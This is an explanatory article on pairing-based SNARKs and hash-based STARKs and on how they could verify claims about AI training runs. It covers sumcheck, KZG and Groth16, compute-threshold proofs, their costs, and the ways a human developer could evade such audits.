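# Pairing-based SNARKs and hash-based STARKs for proofs about AI training

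## Background: how a short proof can vouch for a long computation

A succinct proof is a short file which shows that someone carried out a long computation as stated. Checking the file takes far less work than repeating the computation, and the file need not reveal the private inputs. The theory dates from the 1980s and 1990s but was impractical for a long time. According to Thaler's textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023), naive implementations would have taken trillions of years, even for very short computations. The proofs have since become efficient enough for blockchains to use them routinely, and several research groups now want to use them for AI training. A developer could then prove, for example, how much computing went into a model while keeping the model and its training data private.

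Such proofs are mainly built from either elliptic curves or hash functions. Elliptic curves give very small proofs, but a large enough quantum computer could forge them. Hash-based proofs are larger and have no known efficient quantum attack. People may want to rely on a claim about training for years after the run, so the choice depends on quantum resistance as well as proof size.

### Statement and witness

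A developer might tell an auditor that it trained a particular model on particular data in at most N steps, where a step is one update of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer is the *prover* and the auditor is the *verifier*. The developer has *committed* to the model and the data, meaning that it has published a short fingerprint of each that fixes its contents without revealing them.

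The *statement* is everything public: the two fingerprints, the model's architecture, the starting weights or the random seed used to generate them, the update rule and N. The *witness* is the private material that makes the statement true, here the final weights, the training data and every intermediate value. An auditor with the witness could check the claim directly by redoing the training, but that would take as much computation as the original run, and the developer won't hand the witness over.

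Not every proof about a trained model has this form. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves the narrower claim that a language model's committed weights reach a stated score on test sequences the auditor picks after the commitment. It does not prove how the developer arrived at those weights. A proof covers exactly the relation that someone wrote down, so the wording of that relation matters a great deal.

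### Four properties

*Completeness* means that an honest developer with a true claim can get the auditor to accept it. Software that rejects every proof cannot be fooled and leaks nothing, but it lacks completeness, so it is useless.

*Soundness* means that no prover can get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. If the auditor's software checked everything except the step counter, honest developers would still pass and their secrets would stay secret, but the system would be unsound because a developer who trained for twice N steps would also pass. Practical succinct proofs are, strictly speaking, *arguments*, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Convincing proofs of false statements do exist, but finding one is assumed to take more computation than any prover can perform. Quantum computers matter because they change which computations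 are feasible.

*Knowledge soundness* is a stronger requirement: the prover must actually hold a witness. It implies ordinary soundness, since a false statement has no witness. The difference matters here because a fingerprint is only a few hundred bits long. There are vastly more possible datasets and models than fingerprints, so almost any two fingerprints belong to *some* dataset and *some* model trained on it. Even if the developer made up two random strings, the claim that such data and weights exist would almost certainly be true. Thaler gives a simpler example, in which a prover claims to know an input that hashes to a given value. Such an input generally exists, so a verifier who accepts everybody is sound in the ordinary sense. The formal definition of knowledge soundness uses an *extractor*, an efficient algorithm that may run the prover's program many times, rewind it and feed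 it different challenges. If an extractor can get a witness out of any successful prover, the prover must have had one. The auditor can't do this herself, because she gets only one run.

*Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. A developer who sends the auditor the weights, the data and all the intermediate values satisfies the other three properties but not this one. Formally, zero knowledge requires a *simulator*, an efficient program that produces transcripts indistinguishable from real ones without having the witness. The auditor therefore learns nothing from the real proof that she couldn't have learned by running the simulator herself. The simulator can produce convincing transcripts without a witness because it can pick the verifier's challenges first and fit the answers to them. A real prover has to commit before seeing the challenge,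 so the simulator's existence doesn't contradict soundness.

### From a training run to polynomials

The first step is to write the computation as equations over a *finite field*. The simplest kind consists of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every result reduced modulo p (if p is 7, then 5 + 4 = 2). One training step consists of a forward pass through the model, a backward pass and an update of the weights. Its matrix multiplications become many multiply-and-add equations. Functions such as exponentials don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications, so the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a precomputed table, a technique called *lookup*. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measures six provers, all of which work on models converted to integers or fixed-point numbers. The proof therefore covers the rounded computation, and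 an auditor should ask whether the developer actually ran that computation.

One wrong value among a trillion can be enough to falsify the result, and checking a random sample of the equations would almost certainly miss it. The prover therefore treats the whole table of intermediate values as values of a polynomial, and the equations become claims about polynomials. This is useful because, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points, where |F| is the size of the field. A table of 2⁴⁰ entries, about a trillion, fits a polynomial in 40 variables whose total degree is at most 40. Changing a single entry changes the polynomial almost everywhere. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the old and new versions agree at a random point with probability below 2⁻¹²².

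### Sumcheck, with numbers

Many of the claims that come up are about sums; each entry of a matrix product is one. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. Thaler works through an example with the polynomial

g(X₁, X₂, X₃) = 2X₁³ + X₁X₃ + X₂X₃.

The three variables can be set to 0 or 1 in eight ways, and the eight values of g add up to 12. To prove this, the prover first sums over X₂ and X₃ only, leaving X₁ open, which gives 8X₁³ + 2X₁ + 1. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 11, add up to 12. She then picks a random number, say 2, and calculates the polynomial's value there, 64 + 4 + 1 = 69. This reduces the claim about eight values to a claim about four, that g(2, X₂, X₃) sums to 69. The next two rounds handle X₂ and X₃ in the same way, leaving the claim that g(2, 3, 6) = 46, which the verifier checks by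 evaluating g once.

Suppose a cheating prover claims that the sum is 13. The correct polynomial would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one.

| Round | Honest polynomial | Cheater's polynomial | Random point | Honest value there | Cheater's value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 2 | 69 | 71 |
| 2 | 34 + X | 35 + X | 3 | 37 | 38 |
| 3 | 16 + 5X | 16 + 6X | 6 | 46 | 52 |

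Each fake polynomial passes its own check (1 + 12 = 13, then 35 + 36 = 71, then 16 + 22 = 38), but leaves the cheater with a new false claim to defend. At the end the verifier calculates g(2, 3, 6), gets 46 instead of 52 and rejects. The cheater escapes only if the fake and honest polynomials agree at one of the random points. With v variables and degree at most d in each, the probability of this is at most vd/|F|, which is 9/|F| here. In practice the field has at least about 2¹²⁸ elements, so the probability is negligible.

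### Commitments and challenges

For the last check, the verifier has to evaluate g at one point, but in a training proof g comes from the witness, which she may not see and has no time to read. So before the first round, the prover sends a *polynomial commitment*, a short value that fixes the polynomial. At the end, the prover *opens* the commitment at the random point by sending the polynomial's value there and a short proof that the value is right. The commitment has to come first because a prover who could still change the polynomial after seeing the random point would pick one that passes the check.

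So far, the verifier has to take part live to send random challenges. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* removes this requirement. The prover computes each challenge by hashing everything that came before, and anyone can recompute the hashes later. The hashed data must include the statement being proved. Thaler reports that several popular systems left it out, which led to critical vulnerabilities because a cheater could finish the transcript first and then look for a public input that fit it.

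Even when done properly, replacing the live auditor with a hash function makes cheating easier. A cheater facing a live auditor gets one attempt per conversation, but a cheater working alone with a hash function can retry unnoticed for as long as the money lasts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. Against a live auditor, at one attempt per second, 2³⁰ attempts would take more than 30 years and succeed with probability of only about 2⁻³⁰. Offline, around 2⁶⁰ hash evaluations are enough for a forgery, and in 2020 almost 2⁶⁴ evaluations of SHA-1, an older hash function, cost $45,000. The usual advice is therefore to aim for 100 or 128 *bits of security*, meaning that a forgery should take about 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps. If only the auditor needs convincing, she could keep the live version, but outsiders would then have to take her word for the result.

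### Hashes and elliptic curves

A cryptographic *hash function* turns an input of any length into a short output, often 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output (a *collision*). A *Merkle tree* uses a hash function to commit to a long list. The prover hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value remains, the *Merkle root*. To open one entry, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root and checks that it matches. For a list of a trillion entries, that takes about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. To open the same entry in two different ways, the prover would need a collision somewhere on the path. The root commits the prover to a list but doesn't restrict what the list contains, so hash-based polynomial commitments also need a test that the entries come from a polynomial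 of low degree. The best-known such test is FRI.

An *elliptic-curve group* is a set of points, most of them pairs of field elements that satisfy a certain cubic equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a copies of a point G gives aG, which a computer can calculate quickly by repeated doubling, even if a has 77 digits. Finding a from G and aG is the *discrete logarithm problem*. In a well-chosen group of about 2²⁵⁶ points, the best known method for solving it on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. To commit to a list of numbers, the prover can multiply each number by a different fixed public point and add the results. The sum is a single point, however long the list.

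A prover who can compute discrete logarithms can open the same commitment to different lists. Suppose the list has two entries and the public points are G and H. The list (7, 1) gives the commitment 7G + H. If the prover finds out that H = 5G, they know that this commitment equals 12G, and that 2G + 2H also equals 12G. They can then open the commitment as either (7, 1) or (2, 2), and choose which after seeing the challenge.

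### Shor and Grover

Shor's algorithm lets a quantum computer solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem efficiently. Its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the numbers, so moving to a larger curve helps very little. Commitments that rely on this problem no longer bind the prover, and false statements become provable. However, Mallick, Zeldin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantum Disruption* that the zero-knowledge property of these systems often doesn't depend on any hard problem, in which case it survives.

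Grover's algorithm is a general search method and much weaker. It searches M possibilities in about √M steps, so finding an input for a given 256-bit hash takes about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. Merkle trees depend on collisions being hard to find, and an ordinary computer can find one for a 256-bit hash in about 2¹²⁸ steps. Grover's algorithm combined with random sampling reduces this, in principle, to about 2⁸⁵. The remedy in Thaler is to lengthen the hash from 256 bits to 384, which makes proofs somewhat larger but doesn't change the design.

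### What the names mean

SNARK stands for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge" and STARK for "scalable transparent argument of knowledge". According to the tutorial *Anatomy of a STARK*, *scalable* means that the prover's time grows only slightly faster than the computation and the verifier's time grows far more slowly. *Transparent* means that there is no secret setup. The terms overlap, since applying the Fiat–Shamir transform to a STARK normally produces a SNARK, and most STARKs in use are SNARKs. According to the glossary zkjargon, people now use "STARK" for any transparent SNARK that relies only on hash functions.

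The prefix "zk", for zero knowledge, is no more reliable. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that zkRollups, which compress batches of blockchain transactions, typically need only short proofs and don't use zero knowledge. The difference matters to a developer who wants to keep model weights secret, because a proof without zero knowledge may leak information about them.

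The most important difference between proof systems is the commitment scheme, which is largely independent of the interactive part. The interactive part of PlonK, for example, has been used with three different schemes. PlonK itself normally uses KZG, which needs a secret setup and a *pairing* (an extra operation, available only on special curves, that lets the verifier check a multiplication of hidden numbers). Halo 2 uses Bulletproofs, which needs an elliptic curve but no pairing or secret setup. Plonky2 uses FRI, which needs only hashes. Of the three systems, only Plonky2 is plausibly secure against a quantum computer.

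| Group | What the commitments use | Examples | Secret setup? | Known efficient quantum forgery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based | Elliptic curves with a pairing | KZG, Groth16 | Usually | Yes |
| Discrete-log-based, without pairings | Ordinary elliptic curves | Hyrax, Bulletproofs | No | Yes |
| Hash-based | Hash functions and error-correcting codes | FRI, Ligero, Brakedown | No | No |

"Discrete-log-based" in the wider sense covers the first two rows, since pairing-based systems also fail once discrete logarithms are easy to compute. The word "usually" allows for Dory, a scheme that uses pairings but needs no secret setup. Groth16 also fits the table slightly awkwardly. It is a complete proof system with pairings at its core, so swapping in a different commitment scheme cannot make it quantum-resistant.

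## What proposals want to prove about AI training

### Who wants the proofs

Lawmakers use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of how capable and risky it might be. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A US executive order set a similar threshold of 10²⁶ until the government revoked it in 2025. Both relied on developers to report their own totals. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that regulators had no choice, because no technical method exists for checking a developer's claims about a training run.

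Rival states have even less reason to trust each other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check that the other was keeping an agreement, assuming that well-resourced governments will try to cheat. Inspectors check compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has never had a verification regime. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

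*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two countries. In the model, cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. If the monitoring uses succinct proofs, checking a proof takes little computation, but generating one takes much more, and how much depends heavily on the claim.

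### Five kinds of claim

The claim closest to existing law is that a training run stayed within a limit on *total compute*, such as 10²⁵ operations. A claim about the *type of workload* might be that the run was ordinary pre-training, with no reinforcement learning. A claim about *data content* might be that a public classifier flags less than 0.1% of the training data as dangerous biology.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a stricter data claim for the small adapters that developers often train on top of a finished model. The developer commits to a list of permitted data and to quotas for each source. If the developer swaps in a sample from outside the list, skips an update or exceeds a quota, the proof fails. The auditor sees only hashes, budgets and confirmation that the run met the policy.

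*Faithful execution* is the claim that the declared procedure, run on the committed data and starting weights, produced the final weights. The other three claims depend on it to some extent, since a count of declared operations means little if the developer ran something else. It also takes the most computation to prove, because the proof covers every forward pass, backward pass and update. Some systems prove only one aspect of each step. Xia and colleagues give the example of differentially private training, where the proof shows that the developer limited each training example's influence and added the promised random noise.

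The last kind of claim is about the *outcome*: the committed model reaches a stated score. It says nothing about the run.

Proving that a training run followed a rule does not show that the rule is a good one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone could verify perfectly that a model used fewer than a given number of operations and still not know whether it is dangerous.

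### Commitments, hashes and a network tap

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang have the most detailed plan for proving the first four kinds of claim about a very large training run. Their plan covers pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for dense models, which use all their weights on every input.

Before the run, the developer writes a *training specification*, a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It lists the layers and their sizes, the numerical precision, the update rule, the way the chips exchange data and the random seed that determines the order of the data. The developer then publishes a single hash,

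h = H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(starting weights) ),

where H is a hash function, "root" is a Merkle root and ‖ joins strings end to end. The specification itself stays private.

The run also has to be reproducible to the last bit, which ordinary training is not. Chips round after each floating-point operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. GPU software normally lets the order vary for speed, so the developer has to fix the order and accept some slowdown.

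At every training step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six tables of intermediate values per layer. The developer publishes these roots in a *hash chain*, where each entry depends on the one before, so changing an old entry would change every later entry.

So far all the evidence comes from the developer, which could invent consistent numbers for a computation that never happened. The auditor therefore installs a passive tap on the cables between servers. The tap hashes the traffic, and a later proof must show that the same values appear in both the developer's tables and the recorded messages. A weaker variant uses programmable network cards that sign their own records. Neither the tap nor the cards can observe traffic between chips inside one server. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar device and treats its records as raw evidence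 of compute use for other methods to analyse.

Finally, the developer has to keep old weights to answer questions about them. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, each copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so copies from the last 100 steps take 81 terabytes. Keeping every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. The developer can instead reconstruct older steps from occasional checkpoints, or the auditor can examine each batch of steps before the developer deletes it. If the developer cannot produce a value the auditor selects, the auditor rejects the run rather than picking another value.

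### Three proofs and a running counter

The first of the three proof types is the *genesis proof*. After the developer publishes h, the auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them from the starting weights and proves that the step followed the specification. This ties the specification to code that actually runs, whereas h alone would only record the developer's intent.

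The developer then produces *step proofs*, either throughout the run or after it. The auditor names a step, a table of intermediate values and some random entries in the table. The developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its GPUs and feeds the results to a *zkVM*, a system that proves the correct execution of ordinary compiled programs. The program in the zkVM checks the supplied values against the published Merkle roots and recalculates only the selected entries.

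The auditor must not reveal her selection too early, because a developer who knew it could cheat everywhere else. In the version that Peigné and colleagues analyse, she commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only once the hash chain is complete. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries she checks.

The third type, the *ex-ante attestation*, turns a promise made at the start into a condition on every later proof. For a compute limit, each step proof carries a counter,

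F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ F_max,

where F_step is the number of operations in one step according to the specification. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If a run of that size had 100,000 equal steps, each would add 3.8 × 10²⁰, and a developer that had promised to stay below 10²⁵ could not produce a valid proof for step 26,316. The same method works for numbers of steps or tokens. For data content, the proof opens random items of the dataset and runs the public classifier on them.

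The counter adds up only what the specification declares, so the auditor also needs to catch a developer that does more than it declares. The obvious ways to do this are detectable. A model with wider layers has a Merkle tree of the wrong shape, a model with extra layers produces gradients that don't match the declared ones, and extra steps produce extra rounds of traffic at the tap. A developer that doubles its dataset will use uncommitted data in about half of its steps, so seven random checks catch it with probability 1 − 2⁻⁷, or about 99%. If the developer adds only 10% extra data, the auditor needs 49 checks for about the same probability.

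### What 4,605 samples catch

The sumcheck protocol would be the natural way to check large matrix products, but it needs exact arithmetic. With floating-point rounding, the verifier's shortcut gets a slightly different answer even when the GPU was right, because it adds the numbers in a different order. Earlier systems avoid this problem by converting the model to integers. Peigné and colleagues want to prove the computation that the GPU actually did, so they recalculate individual entries, rounding included. Doing this for every entry would take far too much computation, so they recalculate only a sample.

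If a fraction f of the entries in a table is wrong, and the auditor picks k entries at random after the developer has committed to the table, she misses all the wrong ones with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. For f = 1% and k = 4,605, this is about 10⁻²⁰. This probability depends strongly on f.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all | Samples needed for a 10⁻²⁰ chance |
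|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 10⁻²⁰⁰ | about 440 |
| 1% | about 10⁻²⁰ | about 4,600 |
| 0.1% | about 1% | about 46,000 |
| 0.01% | about 63% | about 460,000 |

The chance of detection depends on the share of wrong entries in the table, not the table's size, so the method is good at catching widespread cheating but likely to miss a few altered values. Altering a few values in one table would rarely gain a developer much, and errors that spread to later layers give the auditor more chances to notice them. Peigné and colleagues still consider it an open question how small a deviation a cheater could profit from.

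The auditor also samples the steps, and her odds of catching an error are much worse here. If 1% of the steps are wrong and she checks 1,000, she misses them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁻⁵. If only one step in 100,000 is wrong, she has about a 1% chance of finding it. A developer could use that one step to replace the weights with those of a different model. Baker and colleagues describe a version of this attack in which the developer combines parts of separate runs, so that only the steps connecting them are wrong. They suggest tests that take little compute on every part of the run, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

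The main text of the Peigné paper states that a developer cannot exceed its committed limit without breaking the proof system. This claim is too strong because the protocol proves only some of the steps. The security appendix more accurately calls the guarantee "detection-grade". The zkVM proof gives near-certainty about the entries it covers, but the claim about the whole run is statistical.

### The estimated cost and what could go wrong

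Peigné and colleagues estimate that all this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of the added cost comes from making training reproducible. They measured a slowdown of 1.6–8.2%, depending on the length of the training sequences, though this was for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Hashing adds an estimated 0.5–1.5%, and a typical set of audits about 0.3%. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029 counting from June 2026, and that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years.

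These are projections for a system that nobody has built, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass. An earlier system, Kaizen, did this for an image network with 10 million parameters, but only in integer arithmetic. Nobody has done it for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The paper's first target is a transformer with a million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If that fails, the paper says, the protocol would have to be redesigned.

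Progress also depends on solving two other problems. Making the backward pass of attention (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other) reproducible slows that operation by 23–82%, with larger slowdowns for longer sequences. The network tap is useful only if someone can work out which bytes on the cable correspond to which entries in the developer's tables. The standard communication software has no stable public format for this, so matching them may require a modified version of the software or the vendor's help.

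Large runs also often split single matrix products across the chips in a server. The available settings that make the resulting traffic between chips reproducible lose 64–89% of the bandwidth, and the 2–10% estimate doesn't include this loss. The proposed remedy is custom software that doesn't exist yet.

A run of this size might contain 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning. Even one such error is indistinguishable from tampering, so it can make an honest developer look guilty. If an auditor tolerates these errors, a dishonest developer can pass off tampering as a hardware fault.

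The base protocol doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Prominent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, so the protocol couldn't handle their training runs.

### A factor of 500,000

Earlier assessments were much more pessimistic. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit concluded that such proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. According to the Peigné paper, Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead at a factor of about 500,000. At that rate, a proof for a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion.

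One estimate is 10% of the cost of training and another is 500,000 times that cost, mainly because they cover different amounts of proving. Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving one full training step, with 4,605 sampled entries per matrix product, would cost about $14,000. Their typical audit includes ten of these proofs, plus many smaller checks. Proving all 100,000 steps in the same way would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Proving every entry instead of a sample would multiply this by roughly another 100,000, bringing the total to more than a million times the cost of training, which is, if anything, higher than the figure from Baker and colleagues.

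So the two estimates of the computation needed to prove the whole run hardly differ. The new design needs little computation because it proves only a small part of the run and relies on random selection to cover the rest. This may work well for a compute threshold, where a cheater has to deviate on a large scale, but it works less well where a single bad step could matter.

Baker and colleagues also objected that a proof would reveal the model's architecture, which was true of earlier designs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that proofs of training hide the data and the weights but not the training procedure, because the public verification algorithm effectively contains it. The procedure is often a trade secret. Peigné and colleagues avoid this problem by writing one public checking program for all models and giving it the specification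 as a private input. The auditor learns the model's number of layers and approximate size, but not the rest of the specification.

Not every plan that uses network taps relies on zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a plan that also captures traffic and samples from committed records. Its "tentative plan A" is to run the evaluation on isolated computers. Zero-knowledge proofs are plan B, in case they mature and become the better choice.

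### Proving the outcome instead

An auditor who only cares what the finished model can do may not need a proof about the training run. zkLLMPoT, an October 2026 system by Liang and colleagues, is designed for such an auditor. The auditor chooses a scoring method and an acceptable range of scores before the developer commits to the weights, and chooses the test sequences afterwards.

The proof covers one forward evaluation, so producing it takes the same amount of computation whether training took a thousand steps or a million, but Kaizen has to prove every training iteration separately. The estimated proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model is a little over two minutes. This estimate is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs, not the measured time for a complete proof.

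The score can be almost anything a formula can calculate from the model's outputs. Liang and colleagues suggest the usual prediction loss, the difference in loss between two groups of people, or a measure of how the model responds to harmful requests. An unusually low loss on a particular text can suggest that the model memorised it. They also cite earlier experiments in which extra training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference easily large enough to show up in the proof.

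The statement leaves out the training itself, though. A developer could have used ten times the declared compute, trained on forbidden data or stolen the weights, and the proof would be equally valid, so it can't be used to enforce a compute threshold. It also holds only for an integer copy of the weights and for the sequences the auditor chose. A good score is decent evidence that a model has a skill, but a bad score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since a developer may have trained it to do badly on such tests. The architecture is also public. The commitments rely on elliptic-curve discrete logarithms, so someone with a quantum computer could forge the result.

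### Runs that nobody declares

Suppose a developer promises to stay below 10²⁵ operations. It trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and proves this. It then copies the weights to another data centre, trains for another 5 × 10²⁴ operations and releases the second model. The proof about the first run is still valid. To detect the extra training, the auditor has to check whether the released model has the committed weights. If the developer only uses the second model internally, the auditor may have nothing to check.

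A developer could also do the extra run first, in secret, and begin the declared run with the resulting weights. The counter would still start from zero, because the protocol of Peigné and colleagues commits the developer to its starting weights but does not establish where they came from. The paper leaves proof of the weights' origin to a later upgrade. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring verifiably random starting weights, which would close this particular gap.

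A succinct proof supports the claim that a run happened as described, but a treaty usually also needs evidence that there were no other runs. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declarations about AI chip use are accurate; checking that the declared models, data and code comply with the rules; ruling out undeclared uses of known clusters; and ruling out hidden clusters. Proofs can help with the first two. Network taps help with the third, but only on cables where the auditor has installed them. A cheater will exploit the task with the weakest checks, so stronger proofs about declared runs add little if hidden runs are easy to carry out.

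Other methods have to fill the gap. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre accounts for enough of its chips' activity to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Inspectors can also track chips from the factory onwards, and whistleblowers can report secret sites. These methods become harder to use over time, and also if developers can spread a run over many small sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. In Gan's model, growth in computing power during a pause lets a secret project catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable only through month 18.9.

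## How pairing-based proofs work and why they need a secret setup

The smallest succinct proofs are less than 200 bytes, however long the computation they prove. They get this small by hiding numbers in points on an elliptic curve and letting the verifier check equations between the hidden numbers.

### Multiplying hidden numbers

For a public point G, the point aG hides the number a, since recovering a is a discrete logarithm problem. Hidden numbers are easy to add, since aG + bG = (a + b)G, and anyone can multiply a hidden number by a known one. But nobody knows an efficient way to get from aG and bG to abG. (Many papers write gᵃ instead of aG, which is why cryptographers talk about calculating "in the exponent".)

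A *pairing* supplies one such multiplication. As defined by Groth, in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*, it takes a point from a group generated by G and a point from a group generated by H, and gives an element of a third group:

e(aG, bH) = ab · e(G, H).

All three groups have the same prime number of elements, and arithmetic on the hidden numbers is modulo that prime. If someone publishes aG, bH and cG and claims that c = ab, anyone can test whether e(aG, bH) = e(cG, H) without learning a, b or c. The pairing's output is in the third group and can't be used as input to another pairing, so the product can't be multiplied by another hidden number. Pairing-based proofs therefore have to reduce everything to equations in which each term multiplies at most two hidden numbers.

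### The KZG commitment

*Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*, by Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, builds the KZG polynomial commitment from a pairing and a fact from school algebra. Dividing p(x) − y by x − z leaves no remainder if and only if p(z) = y.

The setup picks a random secret number τ and publishes the points G, τG, τ²G and so on up to the highest degree needed, plus H and τH. These points are the *structured reference string*, and from then on nobody should know τ.

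In a small example, the groups have 17 elements (real ones have about 2²⁵⁶), the secret is τ = 5 and the polynomial is p(x) = x² + 3. Since 5² = 25, which is 8 modulo 17, the published points are G, 5G and 8G. The prover sees these points but not the numbers 5 and 8.

To commit to p, the prover multiplies each published point by the matching coefficient of p and adds the results, which gives C = 8G + 3G = 11G. This equals p(τ)G, because 5² + 3 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17, and the prover computed it without knowing that τ is 5.

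Now the verifier asks for the value at z = 2, which is y = 7. The prover calculates the quotient

(x² + 3 − 7) / (x − 2) = x + 2

and commits to it in the same way, giving W = 5G + 2G = 7G. (This 7 has nothing to do with the value 7.) The point W is the whole opening proof. The quotient times τ − z should equal p(τ) − y, and since that is a single multiplication of hidden numbers, the verifier can check it with pairings:

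e(W, τH − zH) = e(C − yG, H).

In the example, the left side hides 7 · (5 − 2) = 21, or 4 modulo 17, and the right side hides 11 − 7 = 4.

Suppose a cheater could open one commitment at z to two different values, y and y′, with proofs W and W′. Subtracting one check from the other shows that W − W′, multiplied by τ − z, equals (y′ − y)G. The cheater knows y′ − y, so they can divide W − W′ by it to get the point 1/(τ − z) · G. Producing such a point from the published points is the *strong Diffie–Hellman problem*, and KZG is binding as long as this problem is hard. Anyone who knows τ can solve it with one division, so they could open a commitment to any value.

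The commitment and the opening proof are each a single point, whatever the polynomial's degree, while a Merkle path gets longer as the list grows. However, the reference string must contain one point per coefficient. A table of a trillion entries, committed as a single polynomial, would need about 48 terabytes of published points at 48 bytes each, so a training proof would have to commit to its data in smaller pieces.

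A plain KZG commitment also contains no randomness, so anyone who guesses the committed data can confirm the guess by recomputing the commitment. For example, an outsider could tell if a "secret" model was a copy of a public one. Kate and colleagues give a second version that prevents this by adding a random polynomial.

### Groth16

Groth16, named after Groth and the year 2016, is a complete proof system, whereas KZG only commits to polynomials. Groth16 starts from equations with one multiplication each, such as (a₁ + 2a₂) · a₃ = a₄, where the aᵢ are the values in the computation.

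The prover combines all n equations into three polynomials. At the first of n fixed points, U, V and W take the values of the first equation's left factor, right factor and result, at the second point those of the second equation, and so on. All the equations hold exactly when UV − W is zero at every one of these points. That is the case when a known polynomial t(x), which is zero at precisely these points, divides UV − W:

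U(x)V(x) = W(x) + h(x)t(x).

If even one equation fails, no polynomial h satisfies this. As in KZG, the verifier checks the identity at a secret point τ. The proof consists of three points, A, B and C, and the verifier accepts if

e(A, B) = e(αG, βH) + e(S, γH) + e(C, δH).

Here α, β, γ and δ are four more setup secrets, and the verifier calculates S from the public statement. Leaving out some random masks, A hides α + U(τ) and B hides β + V(τ). Multiplying these and replacing UV with W + ht gives

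αβ + (βU + αV + W) + ht.

The first pairing on the right accounts for αβ. The bracket splits into a public part, which goes into S, and a private part, which goes into C together with ht. The secrets α and β force the prover to use the same witness in all three points, and γ and δ stop it from moving terms between S and C. The masks make the proof zero-knowledge.

The bracket is also why Groth16 needs a separate setup for each *circuit*, or system of equations. The prover doesn't know α and β, so it can't compute βU + αV + W itself. The setup has to publish a ready-made point for every variable, and these points depend on the equations. If a developer adds a layer to the model, the equations change and someone has to run the setup again.

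A Groth16 proof consists of two points from the first group and one from the second, whose points are twice as long on the usual curves. With compressed points, which leave out one coordinate, a proof takes 2 × 32 + 64 = 128 bytes on the curve BN254 and 2 × 48 + 96 = 192 bytes on BLS12-381. Storing both coordinates doubles these sizes. Checking a proof takes three pairings and a little work for each public input.

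Groth ruled out proofs with one point but left two as an open problem, so he did not prove three to be the minimum, although some people say he did. Counting points is also a bit misleading as a measure of proof size, because they differ in length. *Polymath* (Lipmaa, 2024) replaces the long point with a short one and a number, which cuts the proof on BLS12-381 to 176 bytes but makes the prover slower.

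### One setup for every circuit

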